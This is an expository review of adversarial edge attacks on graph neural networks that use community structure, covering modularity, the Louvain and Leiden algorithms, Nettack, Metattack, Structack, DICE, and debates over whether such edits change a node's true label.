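# Community-structure-aware adversarial attacks on graph neural networks and their detectability

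## Background: graph neural networks, communities and attacks on edges

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about the members, or nodes, of a network, using both their attributes and the links between them. The network may consist of scientific papers and their citations, web pages, or people and their friendships. Because the predictions depend on the links, someone can make the model fail by adding or deleting a few of them. A deliberate attempt to do this is called an adversarial attack. Some attacks first divide the network into communities, which are groups of nodes more densely linked to one another than to the rest of the network, and then use the communities to decide which links to change. An attacker can find communities easily, by running an algorithm on the list of links alone. It is less clear how much more damage this does than cruder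 ways of choosing links, or whether changes confined to a small part of a network escape notice.

### Graphs and graph convolution

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. Its adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node. The entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. The degree kᵢ of node i is the number of its edges, which equals the sum of row i. When edges have no direction, A is symmetric, so one edit (one edge added or deleted by the attacker) flips two entries, Aᵢⱼ and Aⱼᵢ. Nodes usually also have features, such as the words in a document, which form a second matrix, X.

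Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced what has become the standard GNN, the graph convolutional network (GCN). It is a stack of layers, and each layer applies the same rule:

H′ = σ(Â H W), with Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2)

Each row of H holds the numbers that currently represent one node, and in the first layer H is X. Ã is the adjacency matrix with 1s on the diagonal, so that every node counts as its own neighbour. D̃ is a diagonal matrix of the node degrees, including each node's link to itself. W is a matrix of weights adjusted during training, and σ is a non-linear function, usually one that turns negative numbers into zero.

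For a single node i, the layer takes a weighted sum of the representations of i and its neighbours, with weight 1/√((kᵢ+1)(kⱼ+1)) for each node j in the sum, and then applies W and σ. An added edge brings a new neighbour into the sum at both ends and raises both degrees, so every existing neighbour counts for less. With two layers, the usual number, a node's prediction depends only on nodes up to two steps away, as long as the learned weights stay fixed.

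The most common task is node classification, where the model learns from a few labelled nodes and predicts the labels of the rest. An online shop might use it to sort its customers into types when it knows the type of only some of them. Researchers usually test on citation networks. Kipf and Welling's version of one such network, Cora, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 word features and seven topics, and they trained their model on only 20 labelled papers per topic. The links can improve accuracy considerably when labels are so scarce. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 0.798 for a two-layer GCN, against 0.559 for a two-layer network that ignored the graph.

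Link prediction deals with pairs of nodes, as in friend suggestions on a social network. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, a survey by Sun, Dou et al. (2018), describes the task as predicting links that are missing from the present network, or links that will form or dissolve later. A GNN does this by computing a representation of each node and turning the pair of representations into a score.

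### Modularity

A partition places every node in exactly one community. To compare partitions one needs a score, and the usual one is modularity, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. For a graph with m edges it is

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes. The factor δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if i and j belong to the same community and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside a community count. Aᵢⱼ indicates whether there is an edge between i and j. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is roughly the expected number of edges between i and j if every edge were cut in half and the halves rejoined at random, because node i has kᵢ half-edges and each meets one of j's with a probability of about kⱼ/2m. Dividing by 2m turns the total into a share of all edges. Q is therefore the share of edges that fall inside communities, minus the share expected by chance in a graph with the same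 degrees.

For work by hand, the form that Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, use is easier:

Q = Σₛ [lₛ/m − (dₛ/2m)²]

Here lₛ is the number of edges inside community s and dₛ is the sum of its nodes' degrees. For example, two triangles joined by one edge form a graph with seven edges. If each triangle is a community, it has three internal edges and a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² to the modularity. Together the two triangles give Q = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.357. Other partitions of this graph score lower. Putting all six nodes in a single community gives exactly 0, and putting each node in its own community gives a total of about −0.17. If an attacker adds a second edge between the triangles, the score of the two-triangle partition drops to 6/8 − 1/2 = 0.25. If the attacker instead deletes the only edge between them, it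 rises to 0.5.

### Finding a partition: Louvain and Leiden

Maximising modularity exactly is NP-hard, so it is impractical on large graphs. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Louvain method, a heuristic that much of the field now relies on.

1. Put every node in a community of its own.
2. Take the nodes one at a time. For each, work out how much Q would change if the node left its community and joined that of one of its neighbours. Make the best such move if it raises Q, and otherwise leave the node where it is.
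3. Keep going round the nodes until a full round moves none of them.
4. Shrink each community to a single node. The edges between two communities become one weighted link, and the edges inside a community become a loop from the new node to itself. Return to step 1 with this smaller graph, and stop when a pass changes nothing.

Step 2 is fast because it uses only local quantities. If a node that is alone in its community has e edges into community s, joining s changes Q by e/m − kᵢdₛ/2m². In the two-triangle example, while every node is still alone, a node at one end of the connecting edge raises Q by 1/7 − 6/98, about 0.08, if it joins a partner in its own triangle, and by 1/7 − 9/98, about 0.05, if it joins the node across the connecting edge, so it joins the partner in its own triangle. After two rounds the triangles have formed, and step 4 turns them into two linked nodes. Merging these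 would bring Q back to 0, so the method stops at Q = 0.357.

Blondel and colleagues partitioned a web graph of 118 million nodes in 152 minutes this way. They note that the output depends on the order in which the method visits the nodes. Their preliminary tests suggested that the order has little effect on modularity. However, partitions with similar modularity can contain different communities, so an attack that picks its edges from the partition may pick different ones on a second run.

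Louvain can also produce communities that are internally disconnected. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) was the first paper to study this defect in detail. Suppose one node holds two halves of a community together and also has many edges elsewhere. Louvain may move that node out. Moving any one of the remaining nodes may not improve the partition, so Louvain leaves them all in place, and the community now consists of two pieces with no path between them inside it. Step 4 then merges the pieces into one node, after which the algorithm cannot separate them. In the paper's experiments, up to 16% of communities were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected, and running Louvain again from its own result made the problem worse.

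Their remedy, the Leiden algorithm, adds a refinement phase before the shrinking step. Within each community, it starts again from single nodes and merges them only where they are well connected, so a community with weakly connected parts splits into several. It then shrinks each of these smaller pieces to a single node, which later passes can still move separately. Traag and colleagues prove that every community Leiden returns is connected. Leiden is also faster than Louvain, since after the first round it revisits only nodes whose neighbourhoods have changed, and it reaches slightly higher modularity. On DBLP, a network of 317,080 nodes, its best modularity over repeated runs was 0.8387, against 0.8262 for Louvain.

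### What modularity gets wrong

Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) name two faults in modularity itself, which affect any method that maximises it, however good the algorithm. Their paper looks back on their method and reuses the title *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*.

Modularity can miss small communities. Fortunato and Barthélemy's example is a ring of 30 cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other) of five nodes each, with a single edge from each clique to the next. The cliques are the obvious communities, yet the partition into 30 cliques scores 0.876, while one that merges neighbouring cliques in pairs scores 0.888. This happens because the number of edges expected by chance between two groups shrinks as the rest of the graph grows. For two triangles joined by one edge, the expected number is 7 × 7/2m, where m is the number of edges in the whole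 graph. When the triangles are the whole graph, this is 3.5, more than the one actual edge, so modularity is higher when they are separate communities. If the same pair is part of a larger graph but has no edges to the rest of it, the expected number falls below one once the graph has 25 edges, and the best partition merges the triangles.

*Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) proves the general result that an optimal partition never splits a connected component with fewer than √(2m) edges. It also uses examples of this kind to show that a single edit, or a single error in the data, can change which communities exist. Once the one edge between the two halves is deleted, every optimal partition separates them. Yet deleting any one edge changes the maximum value of Q by less than 2/m.

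Modularity also finds communities in graphs that have none. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, considered random graphs of 200 nodes in which each pair shares an edge with probability 0.02. If such a graph is split at random into seven equal groups, each group will contain about 8 edges. But there are so many ways to split it that some partition typically has about 36 edges in each group, giving a modularity of roughly 0.49. Fortunato and Barthélemy give 0.3 to 0.4 as the level above which communities are usually real, and this graph exceeds it by chance. The effect is strongest in sparse graphs. McDiarmid and Skerman report that the modularity of a random graph falls off roughly as one over the square root of its average degree, over a wide range of densities. Nodes in Guimerà and colleagues' example have an average of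 about four edges, as do those in Cora. Cora's communities may still be real, but high modularity in a graph this sparse is weak evidence that they are, and an attacker who runs Louvain will get a partition either way.

### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

Attacks differ first in what the attacker can see. In the easiest case, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute how each edit would change its output. More often, the attacker sees the graph, the features and some of the labels but not the victim model, and trains a surrogate in the hope that edits which fool it will also fool the victim. An attacker who sees only edges cannot train a useful surrogate, but can still compute a partition, because modularity depends only on the adjacency matrix A and the degrees. Community information should be most useful in this setting.

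An attacker does not always need to see the whole graph. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) gave their Nettack attack only the part of a citation network nearest the target. Seeing 10% of the graph was enough for Nettack to do serious harm through edits at the target itself, but it needed to see about 75% when it could edit only at other nodes.

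Attacks also differ in when the graph is edited. An evasion attack edits it after training, so the victim model's weights are fixed. A poisoning attack edits it before training, so the model learns from the edited graph. Sun and colleagues describe both with one formula, in which the attacker looks for the permitted edited graph that maximizes the trained model's error. The two cases differ only in whether the model is trained on the clean graph or the edited one. Poisoning is harder to plan because every edit also changes the trained model. Zügner and colleagues nevertheless consider it more realistic for node classification, where the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training and the owner retrains on the current graph.

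An attacker may aim to get one chosen node misclassified or to lower accuracy across the whole graph. To target a single node, an attacker can use a direct attack, which changes the node's own edges, or an influencer attack, which manipulates other nodes instead. A fraudster might use an influencer attack if they control several accounts but not the target account.

Finally, the budget is the number of edits allowed. Papers on overall accuracy mostly state it as a perturbation rate, a share of all edges. A rate of 5% on Kipf and Welling's Cora would be 271 edits. For single targets, Zügner and colleagues allowed the target's degree plus two, a generous budget because it is enough to delete every edge the target has and add two new ones. Some attacks must also be unnoticeable, meaning that a chosen statistic of the graph must stay within a stated tolerance. Nettack, for example, has to keep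 the degree distribution close to the original.

### The attacks used for comparison

Community-guided attacks need something to beat, and four methods serve most often.

Random edits add or delete edges without using any model, but definitions vary. Zügner and colleagues' version connects the target to randomly chosen nodes whose label differs from the target's, so the attacker needs to know the labels.

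Nettack targets one node at a time and can change both edges and features. It first trains a GCN without the non-linear function as a surrogate. At each step, it computes exactly how each permitted edit would change the surrogate's prediction for the target and makes the most damaging edit, continuing until it has used up its edit budget.

Metattack, from *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), poisons the graph to lower overall accuracy. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and computes a meta-gradient, the rate at which the error after training would change with each entry. According to *DeepInsight* (2021), a paper on detecting attacked graphs, the attack then flips the entry with the largest meta-gradient in the permitted direction and repeats the process.

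*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack that optimizes all the edits together. The attack lets each possible edit take any value between 0 and 1, follows the gradient of its objective, projects the result back into the budget after each step, and then converts the fractions into whole edits. The basic version assumes the model's weights are fixed, and a min-max version retrains the model during the attack.

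The most careful of these methods can do far more damage than the crudest. Zügner and colleagues attacked nodes that their surrogate had classified correctly on the clean graph, then retrained a GCN on the attacked graph. On their version of Cora, the GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly without an attack, 61% after random edits and 1% after Nettack. The influencer form of Nettack left 67% correct, so it did less damage than random edits made directly to the target.

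On a network of political blogs, the order was partly different. Adding random edges to nodes with the other label left 36% of the targets correctly classified, compared with 41% for a simple gradient attack, though Nettack again did far better at 6%. An attacker who knew only the blogs' labels could therefore beat one method that used the model's gradients. An attacker who has only a partition of the graph into communities can use it to guess the labels. The guess is useful to the extent that communities match labels, as they tend to under homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share labels or features. When they match, an edge between communities gives a node features from the wrong class.

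## Why edges between communities mislead a graph neural network

The usual argument for adding edges between communities starts from the fact that a GNN represents a node by averaging over its neighbours. Members of a community mostly share a label, so an edge to another community mixes features of the wrong class into the average. The argument also assumes that the new edge leaves the node's correct label unchanged, so that a changed prediction is a mistake. A GCN does average in this way by construction, but the claims about labels hold on only some graphs, and the claim that the correct label never changes is the most doubtful.

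### What an added edge does to the average

Suppose a graph has two classes. Each node has a single feature, which is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the model predicts a node's class from the sign of the average over the node and its neighbours. A +1 node with three neighbours of its own class has an average of 4/4 = 1. If an attacker links it to one node of the other class, the average drops to (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Two such edges bring it to 0.33, three to 0.14 and four to 0, and the fifth makes the prediction wrong. It takes three such edges to misclassify a node with only one neighbour of its own class, and 22 to misclassify a node with 20.

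A GCN weights each neighbour by the degrees of both nodes, so the effect of an added edge depends on the new neighbour's degree as well as the target's. Suppose the target's three original neighbours each have three edges, and one layer gives a weighted sum of 1 before the attack. Linking the target to a −1 node that has two edges, counting the new one, lowers the sum to 0.61. Linking it instead to a −1 hub with 99 edges lowers the sum only to 0.83. The attacker needs four of the low-degree nodes to make the sum negative, compared with 18 hubs.

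Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021), in *Structack*, derive this effect for any number of layers. They leave out the non-linear function, so that K layers amount to multiplying the features K times by the matrix Â. The influence of node w's features on node u's final representation is then a sum over all walks of K steps from u to w. Write d for a node's degree, counting its link to itself. A step from a to b contributes a factor of 1/√(dₐd_b). Each node in the middle of a walk appears in two factors, one for the step in and one for the step out, and so contributes 1/d. The end nodes u and w appear in only one factor each. This gives

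influence of w on u = 1/√(d_u d_w) × Σ (1/d_v₁)(1/d_v₂)…(1/d_v₍K−1₎)

where the sum runs over the walks and v₁, v₂ and so on are the nodes in between. If an attacker joins two nodes that share no neighbours and the model has two layers, there are only two walks. One uses u's link to itself and then the new edge, and the other uses the new edge and then w's link to itself. The influence is therefore (1/√(d_u d_w))(1/d_u + 1/d_w). It is 0.22 if both nodes have d = 3 and 0.014 if both have d = 12, so it shrinks faster than the square root alone would suggest.

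Choosing a low-degree w helps because of how the GCN weights neighbours. A model that takes a plain average gives every neighbour of the target u the weight 1/d_u, regardless of the neighbour's own degree. Hussain and colleagues left other ways of weighting neighbours to future work.

A second layer also brings in the new neighbour's own neighbours. If they belong to the same class as the new neighbour, as they usually do in a community with a shared label, they push the target's representation in the same wrong direction.

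### Linking low-degree and distant nodes

Hussain and colleagues tested the roles of degree and distance on Cora, Citeseer, Cora-ML, Pubmed and the network of political blogs. Each time, they added 5% more edges (253 on their version of Cora) and trained a GCN on the altered graph. In the degree experiment, they sorted the nodes by degree into ten groups of equal size and added edges between random members of each pair of groups. Linking low-degree nodes to each other did more damage than linking high-degree nodes to each other.

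For the distance experiment, Hussain and colleagues picked a random node for each new edge, sorted the other nodes into ten groups by the length of the shortest path to it, and linked it to a random member of one group. Edges to distant nodes lowered accuracy more than edges to nearby ones. The researchers had predicted this because nodes in the same community tend to be close together, so a long-distance edge probably connects two communities. But distant nodes are also more likely to differ in class, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The two findings became the basis of their attack, also called Structack, which needs neither features nor labels.

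Nettack also tends to link its targets to low-degree nodes. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2021) allowed it one edit per target and examined the successful edits. On FB100, a social network in which the average node has about 77 edges, almost all the nodes that Nettack linked to its targets had one or two edges, and none had more than five.

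Low-degree nodes are not necessarily misclassified much more often when an attacker aims at overall accuracy. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, used Metattack to add 25% more edges and compared a GCN's accuracy on all test nodes with its accuracy on nodes of degree five or less. Accuracy was 45.7% on all test nodes and 44.0% on low-degree nodes for Cora, 49.9% and 47.8% for Citeseer, and 56.5% and 57.9% for Pubmed. The comparison probably understates the difference, because most nodes in these graphs have low degrees and so count towards both figures. Within the low-degree group, accuracy generally rose with degree.

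### Communities, classes and neighbourhoods

Communities are determined by the edges alone, whereas classes are based on labels that someone has assigned. Each node has its own k-hop neighbourhood, which contains every node within k steps of it, and these neighbourhoods overlap. In the graph of two triangles joined by one edge, a node at either end of the connecting edge shares its community with two other nodes, but its two-hop neighbourhood is the whole graph.

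A two-layer GCN classifies each node from its two-hop neighbourhood and does not use the community partition. An edge between communities therefore misleads the model only to the extent that communities correspond to classes. If one research topic in a citation graph splits into two communities, an edge between them joins papers on the same topic and may even help. If a community contains several classes, an edge within it can mislead the model by joining nodes of different classes.

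Hussain, Duricic and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impact of Communities on Semi-supervised Classification Using Graph Neural Networks*, measured how much communities contribute by destroying them. They took six graphs and rebuilt each in three ways:

- To keep the communities but not the degrees, they ran Louvain, measured how densely each community was linked to itself and to every other, and drew a new graph with those densities. This kind of random graph is a stochastic block model: each node belongs to a group, and the chance of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups.
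- To keep the degrees but not the communities, they rewired the edges at random while leaving each node with its original number of edges.
- To keep neither, they placed the edges entirely at random.

Nodes kept their features and labels throughout. The researchers trained five kinds of GNN, including the GCN, 2,000 times each on every original graph and 5,000 times on every type of rebuilt graph. They compared the results with those of logistic regression, which used only the features.

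On the four citation networks, all five GNNs clearly beat logistic regression on the original graphs, and removing the communities lowered accuracy much more than removing the degrees did. The results differed on the other two graphs. One was a network of 2,134 Twitter users linked by retweets, where the task was to identify hateful users. A GCN beat logistic regression only slightly there, and another GNN did not beat it. The other was WebKB, a set of 859 university web pages with labels such as "course", "staff" and "student". No GNN beat logistic regression on WebKB, and the graphs that preserved its communities generally gave the lowest accuracy, perhaps because staff pages link to projects more often than to each other.

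To quantify the match between communities and labels, Hussain and colleagues used the uncertainty coefficient

U(L|C) = I(L; C)/H(L)

H(L) is the entropy of the labels, which measures how uncertain a random node's label is, and I(L; C) is how much knowing the node's community reduces that uncertainty. The coefficient is 1 if every community has a single label and 0 if all communities have the same mix of labels. For example, if two labels are equally common and 90% of the nodes in each community share a label, the coefficient is about 0.53. The reported coefficients are 0.691 for Cora-ML, 0.673 for PubMed, 0.647 for CiteSeer and 0.320 for WebKB.

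The true match on WebKB may be even lower than 0.320. Hussain and colleagues calculated the coefficient from only the labelled training and validation nodes, 25 per class, and a small sample spread over many communities will show some match by chance. When they moved nodes between communities at random, the coefficient fell on the other five graphs but hardly changed on WebKB, which suggests that it was already near the chance level. As a guideline, they propose that GNNs are unlikely to work when the coefficient is below about 0.3 and likely to work when it is above about 0.7. None of these four graphs falls outside that range, so the cut-offs are rough. An attacker who knows some labels could still use the same calculation to judge whether a partition is useful.

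### How often a cross-community edge joins different classes

A more direct test is to check the labels at both ends of new edges. *GNNs Getting ComFy* (Rubio-Madrigal, Jamadandi and Burkholz, 2025) does this in a study of how to improve GNNs by changing a graph's edges. One method it examines adds edges that weaken communities. All 500 edges this method added to Cora ran between communities, and 464 (93%) joined papers on different topics. On Chameleon, a graph with low homophily, 348 of 500 (70%) joined different classes. A companion method strengthens communities. Of the within-community edges it added, 12% joined different classes on Cora, compared with 74% on Chameleon. So on Chameleon, whether an edge crossed between communities indicated almost nothing about whether it crossed between classes.

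Even on Cora, the partition may add less than one would expect from the 93%. If the seven topics were equally large, 86% of random pairs of papers would differ in topic anyway. If the communities match the classes, the advantage over chance should be larger on a graph with two equally large classes, where only half of random pairs differ in label.

Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues also added random edges, either inside Louvain communities or between them. A GCN's accuracy on Cora was 86.1% on the original graph, 83.4% after additions between communities and 83.6% after additions inside them. On Citeseer and Pubmed, the two kinds of addition gave results within 0.02 percentage points of each other. These results count somewhat against the view that added edges do harm because they cross community borders. They are not decisive, because the number of added edges was an adjustable setting in a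 method meant to help the model. A fairer test would add the same number of edges in both cases and repeat the comparison with increasing numbers, up to enough to seriously reduce accuracy.

Their theoretical results explain why the match between labels and communities matters. These results are for a stochastic block model with two equal communities and a classifier that sums the features of each node's neighbours. If labels match communities perfectly, the best such classifier makes more errors as edges between communities become more likely. If a node's label matches its community only half the time, the classifier does no better than guessing, however strong the communities are. In simulated graphs of 1,000 nodes, lowering the match from 100% to 95% greatly reduced how much the edge probabilities affected a GCN's performance.

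### Graphs in which unlike nodes link

In heterophily, the opposite of homophily, edges mostly join nodes of different classes, such as predators and prey in a food web. Zhu and colleagues asked which edits harm a GNN in each case, measuring homophily as the share of edges that join nodes of the same class.

A proof for homophilous graphs shows that an edit can increase the error on a target only if it adds an edge to a different class or removes one to the same class. Many edits that reduce homophily in this way do no harm. The proof assumes a two-layer GNN without the non-linear function and a very regular graph, in which nearby nodes have equal degrees and every node has the same mix of neighbours. It also shows that editing the target's own edges does more damage than editing edges further away.

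In heterophilous graphs, whether an edge is harmful depends on the degrees of the two nodes it joins. An edge between different classes is still harmful if either node has a low degree. If both nodes have high degrees and few of their neighbours share their class, an edge within the same class is harmful instead. Suppose there are five classes, the target has 10 edges and the other node has 20. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, a same-class edge is then harmful only if fewer than about 8% of each node's neighbours share its class. An attacker who picks low-degree nodes will rarely meet this exception.

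Their tests with Nettack agree with the theory. On Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer, where 74% to 80% of edges join nodes of the same class, every successful single edit increased heterophily. Judged by the true labels, only half of the successful edits did so on FB100, where the share is 53%, and 65% did on a network of patents, where it is 13%. But all the successful edits joined nodes to which the surrogate GCN had assigned different classes on the clean graph. Success depended on the model's prediction for the new neighbour, which can differ from its true label. An attacker with a partition and no model cannot see those predictions.

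All but one of the edits across the five graphs were additions. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry. Randomly removing up to 30% of edges left GCN accuracy stable, but adding edges between clusters lowered it. The paper attributes the drop to nodes taking in information from the opposite cluster.

If averaging causes the harm, a model that keeps a node's own features apart from its neighbours' should resist better. In the earlier example, suppose the model gives half the weight to the node's own feature and half to the average over its neighbours. With three neighbours of its own class and four of the other, the score is 0.5 − 0.5/7, or about 0.43, compared with 0 under plain averaging, and no number of added edges could make it negative.

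Real features are noisier, but Zhu and colleagues found that processing a node's own features separately from its neighbors' often helps. They let Nettack make as many edits as each target had edges, then trained the models on the attacked graph. On Cora, accuracy on the targets fell from 83% to 18% for a GCN, from 82% to 37% for GraphSAGE, and from 82% to 47% for CPGNN. GraphSAGE and CPGNN both separate the features, though in different ways. Two other models that separate them reached only 22% and 26%, so separation alone does not guarantee much robustness.

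Defences that rely on homophily have a related weakness. GNNGuard, for instance, removes edges between dissimilar nodes. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports that it deletes nearly all edges in the Chameleon graph, so attacks on the edges have no effect. In the same benchmark, defences that assume less homophily, such as RobustGCN and ElasticGNN, behave more consistently across graphs.

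### Whether the correct label stays the same

In image recognition, a person would barely notice an adversarial change, so the correct answer stays the same. With a graph, people can't tell by looking whether a change has altered the correct answer. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) argues that attacks on graphs often change the correct answer along with the prediction.

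A small case shows how. Take a stochastic block model with two equally large groups, A and B, and let a node's group be its label. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.05 if they are in the same group and 0.01 if they are not. Now consider a node whose label is unknown and which has three neighbours, all in A. An edge to a node in A is five times as likely if the unknown node is also in A. Each edge also takes the place of a missing edge, whose probability would have been 0.95 within the group and 0.99 across groups. So each neighbour in A multiplies the odds in favour of A by

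(0.05 × 0.99)/(0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 5.21

and adds ln 5.21 ≈ 1.65 to the log-odds. Three neighbours give +4.95, or a 99% probability that the node belongs to A. (Ignoring the missing edges gives about +4.8.) The attacker now adds four edges to nodes in B. Each subtracts 1.65, which leaves −1.65, or about −1.6 without the correction. The probability of A is now 16%. B has become the most likely label, and a classifier that predicts B is making the best use of the graph in front of it. Four edits are within the budget of degree plus two that Zügner and colleagues allowed for single targets.

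Features make the label harder to overturn. If the node's features favour A by a log-odds of 2, the total log-odds after four added edges is still +0.35, and it takes a fifth edge to change the most likely label.

Gosch and colleagues compare each GNN with the best possible classifier for the random graph, which they can calculate exactly because they know how the graph was made. They call an edit adversarial if it changes the GNN's prediction from right to wrong while the best classifier's answer stays the same. If the best classifier's answer changes and the GNN's does not, they call the GNN over-robust. For example, a model that always predicts the same class looks perfectly robust by the usual measure because no attack can change its predictions, even though its predictions don't depend on the input.

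They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with about as many same-class and different-class edges per node as Cora, and varied how informative the features were. They then linked new nodes to nodes of the other class and counted how often the most likely label changed.

| Distance between class means, in standard deviations | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and graph | Label changes after 1 edge | After 3 edges | After as many edges as the node's degree | After degree plus two |
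|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

The problem is therefore worst where the graph contributes most to the prediction, which is also where attacking the edges is most worthwhile. Gosch and colleagues prove that the quickest way to change the most likely label in these graphs is to add edges to the other class or remove edges to the node's own class. When communities match classes, a community-guided attacker uses the partition to look for these same edits.

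Requiring an attacker to preserve the degree distribution does not prevent them from adding edges between classes. The attacker can take one edge inside class A and one inside class B and swap one endpoint between them, which produces two edges between the classes without changing any node's degree. Repeating this can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one.

All the GNNs they tested were over-robust. For a GCN at a distance of 0.5, with a budget equal to each node's degree, 30.3% of the measured robustness against a deliberately weak attack lay beyond the point where the correct label had changed. This attack links a target to the most similar nodes of the other class. Against Nettack, the figure was 11.4%. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and combines them with the GNN's predictions, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy.

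On real graphs the evidence is weaker, because nobody knows the best possible classifier. On Cora-ML, a similar weak attack had to add more than ten edges to another topic before a GCN changed its prediction for the median paper with a single citation link. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the GCN is over-robust on the most resistant nodes there. They also found that strong attacks rank models in the same order whether or not one corrects for changed labels, although weak attacks may not. Changed labels therefore affect comparisons between models under strong attacks less than they affect the raw drop in accuracy. Limiting edits per node would reduce the problem. Such limits also matter for attacks on overall accuracy, since a total budget of 5% of all edges can still allow many edits at one node.

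How much the objection matters depends on what the label means. Someone who runs a fraudulent account is still a fraudster after linking it to honest users, so the attack has produced a real error, even if the best classifier for unattacked graphs would make the same one. That classifier assumes that edges arise as the random model describes and that no one adds them to deceive. Combining the edges better would not be enough, and the remedy may be to question the edges themselves. Other labels do depend on links. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes a quantum computing paper labeled "Physics" that gains citations from computer science. The GCN then changes its prediction to "Computer Science", and the study treats this as a change in the true label, whereas a robustness test would normally count it as an error.

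There seems to be no direct reply to Gosch and colleagues, but researchers can avoid the difficulty by choosing tasks whose correct answers they can recalculate after an edit. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tests GNNs on counting small patterns, such as cycles of four nodes, and uses only edits whose effect on the true count is known. Researchers cannot calculate in this way what topic a paper has or whether an account is honest.

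## Choosing which nodes to link from a modularity partition

Hussain and colleagues designed Structack for an attacker who sees only a graph's edges but can add up to k edges anywhere in the graph before the victim model trains on it. Structack picks nodes of low centrality, meaning nodes in unimportant positions, and links the least similar pairs. Degree is the simplest measure of centrality. Several measures of similarity need only the edges, and one of them uses a Louvain partition.

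### How Structack pairs nodes

With degree and communities as the two measures, the attack works as follows:

1. Rank the nodes by degree and keep the 2k lowest.
2. Put the k lowest of these in one set and the other k in a second set.
3. Run Louvain on the whole graph.
4. For every pair of communities, compute the edge density, which is the number of edges between them divided by the number of node pairs that could have an edge. Do the same inside each community.
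5. Give each pair of nodes, one from each set, a similarity equal to the density between their communities.
6. Match every node in the first set with a node in the second so that the total similarity is as low as possible, and add an edge between each matched pair.

Step 6 uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the best matching exactly.

For example, suppose a graph has 25 nodes and 50 edges, and Louvain divides it into communities A and B, with ten nodes each, and C, with five. A has 18 of its 45 possible internal edges, a density of 0.40. Five of the 100 possible edges between A and B exist, a density of 0.05. The full table might be:

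| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

At a perturbation rate of 5%, the attacker can add two edges (2.5 rounded down) and so needs the four nodes of lowest degree. Say the lowest two are a₁ in A and b₁ in B, and the next two are b₂ in B and c₁ in C. Structack links a₁ to b₂ and b₁ to c₁, because the densities for those pairs total 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. Linking a₁ to c₁ would use the lowest density in the table, but it would leave b₁ and b₂ to be linked within B, for a total of 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42.

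Each chosen node gets exactly one new edge, so on Cora the attack's 253 edges reach 506 of the 2,485 nodes. Many of these nodes had very few edges before the attack. If a paper's only citation link is to its own topic and it gains one to another topic, its links no longer indicate which topic it belongs to. Gosch and colleagues' objection that an edit can change the correct answer along with the prediction is therefore strongest for the nodes Structack tends to choose.

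### DICE, which needs labels

The usual simple baseline for such attacks is DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally". Its inventors designed it to hide a group in a social network, and "internally" meant inside the group. Researchers who use it against classifiers have replaced communities with classes. *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses both meanings in one paragraph, where it introduces DICE as a modularity-based heuristic about communities, then deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the method in terms of communities.

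*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, the Metattack paper, gives a precise version of DICE. For each edit, DICE randomly chooses whether to delete an edge between nodes of the same class or add one between nodes of different classes. This requires the true label of every node, including the test nodes, which is more information than any of the competing attacks in that paper had. *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defences, includes a label-based DICE and describes it as a widely used baseline. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses predicted labels for nodes whose true labels are missing.

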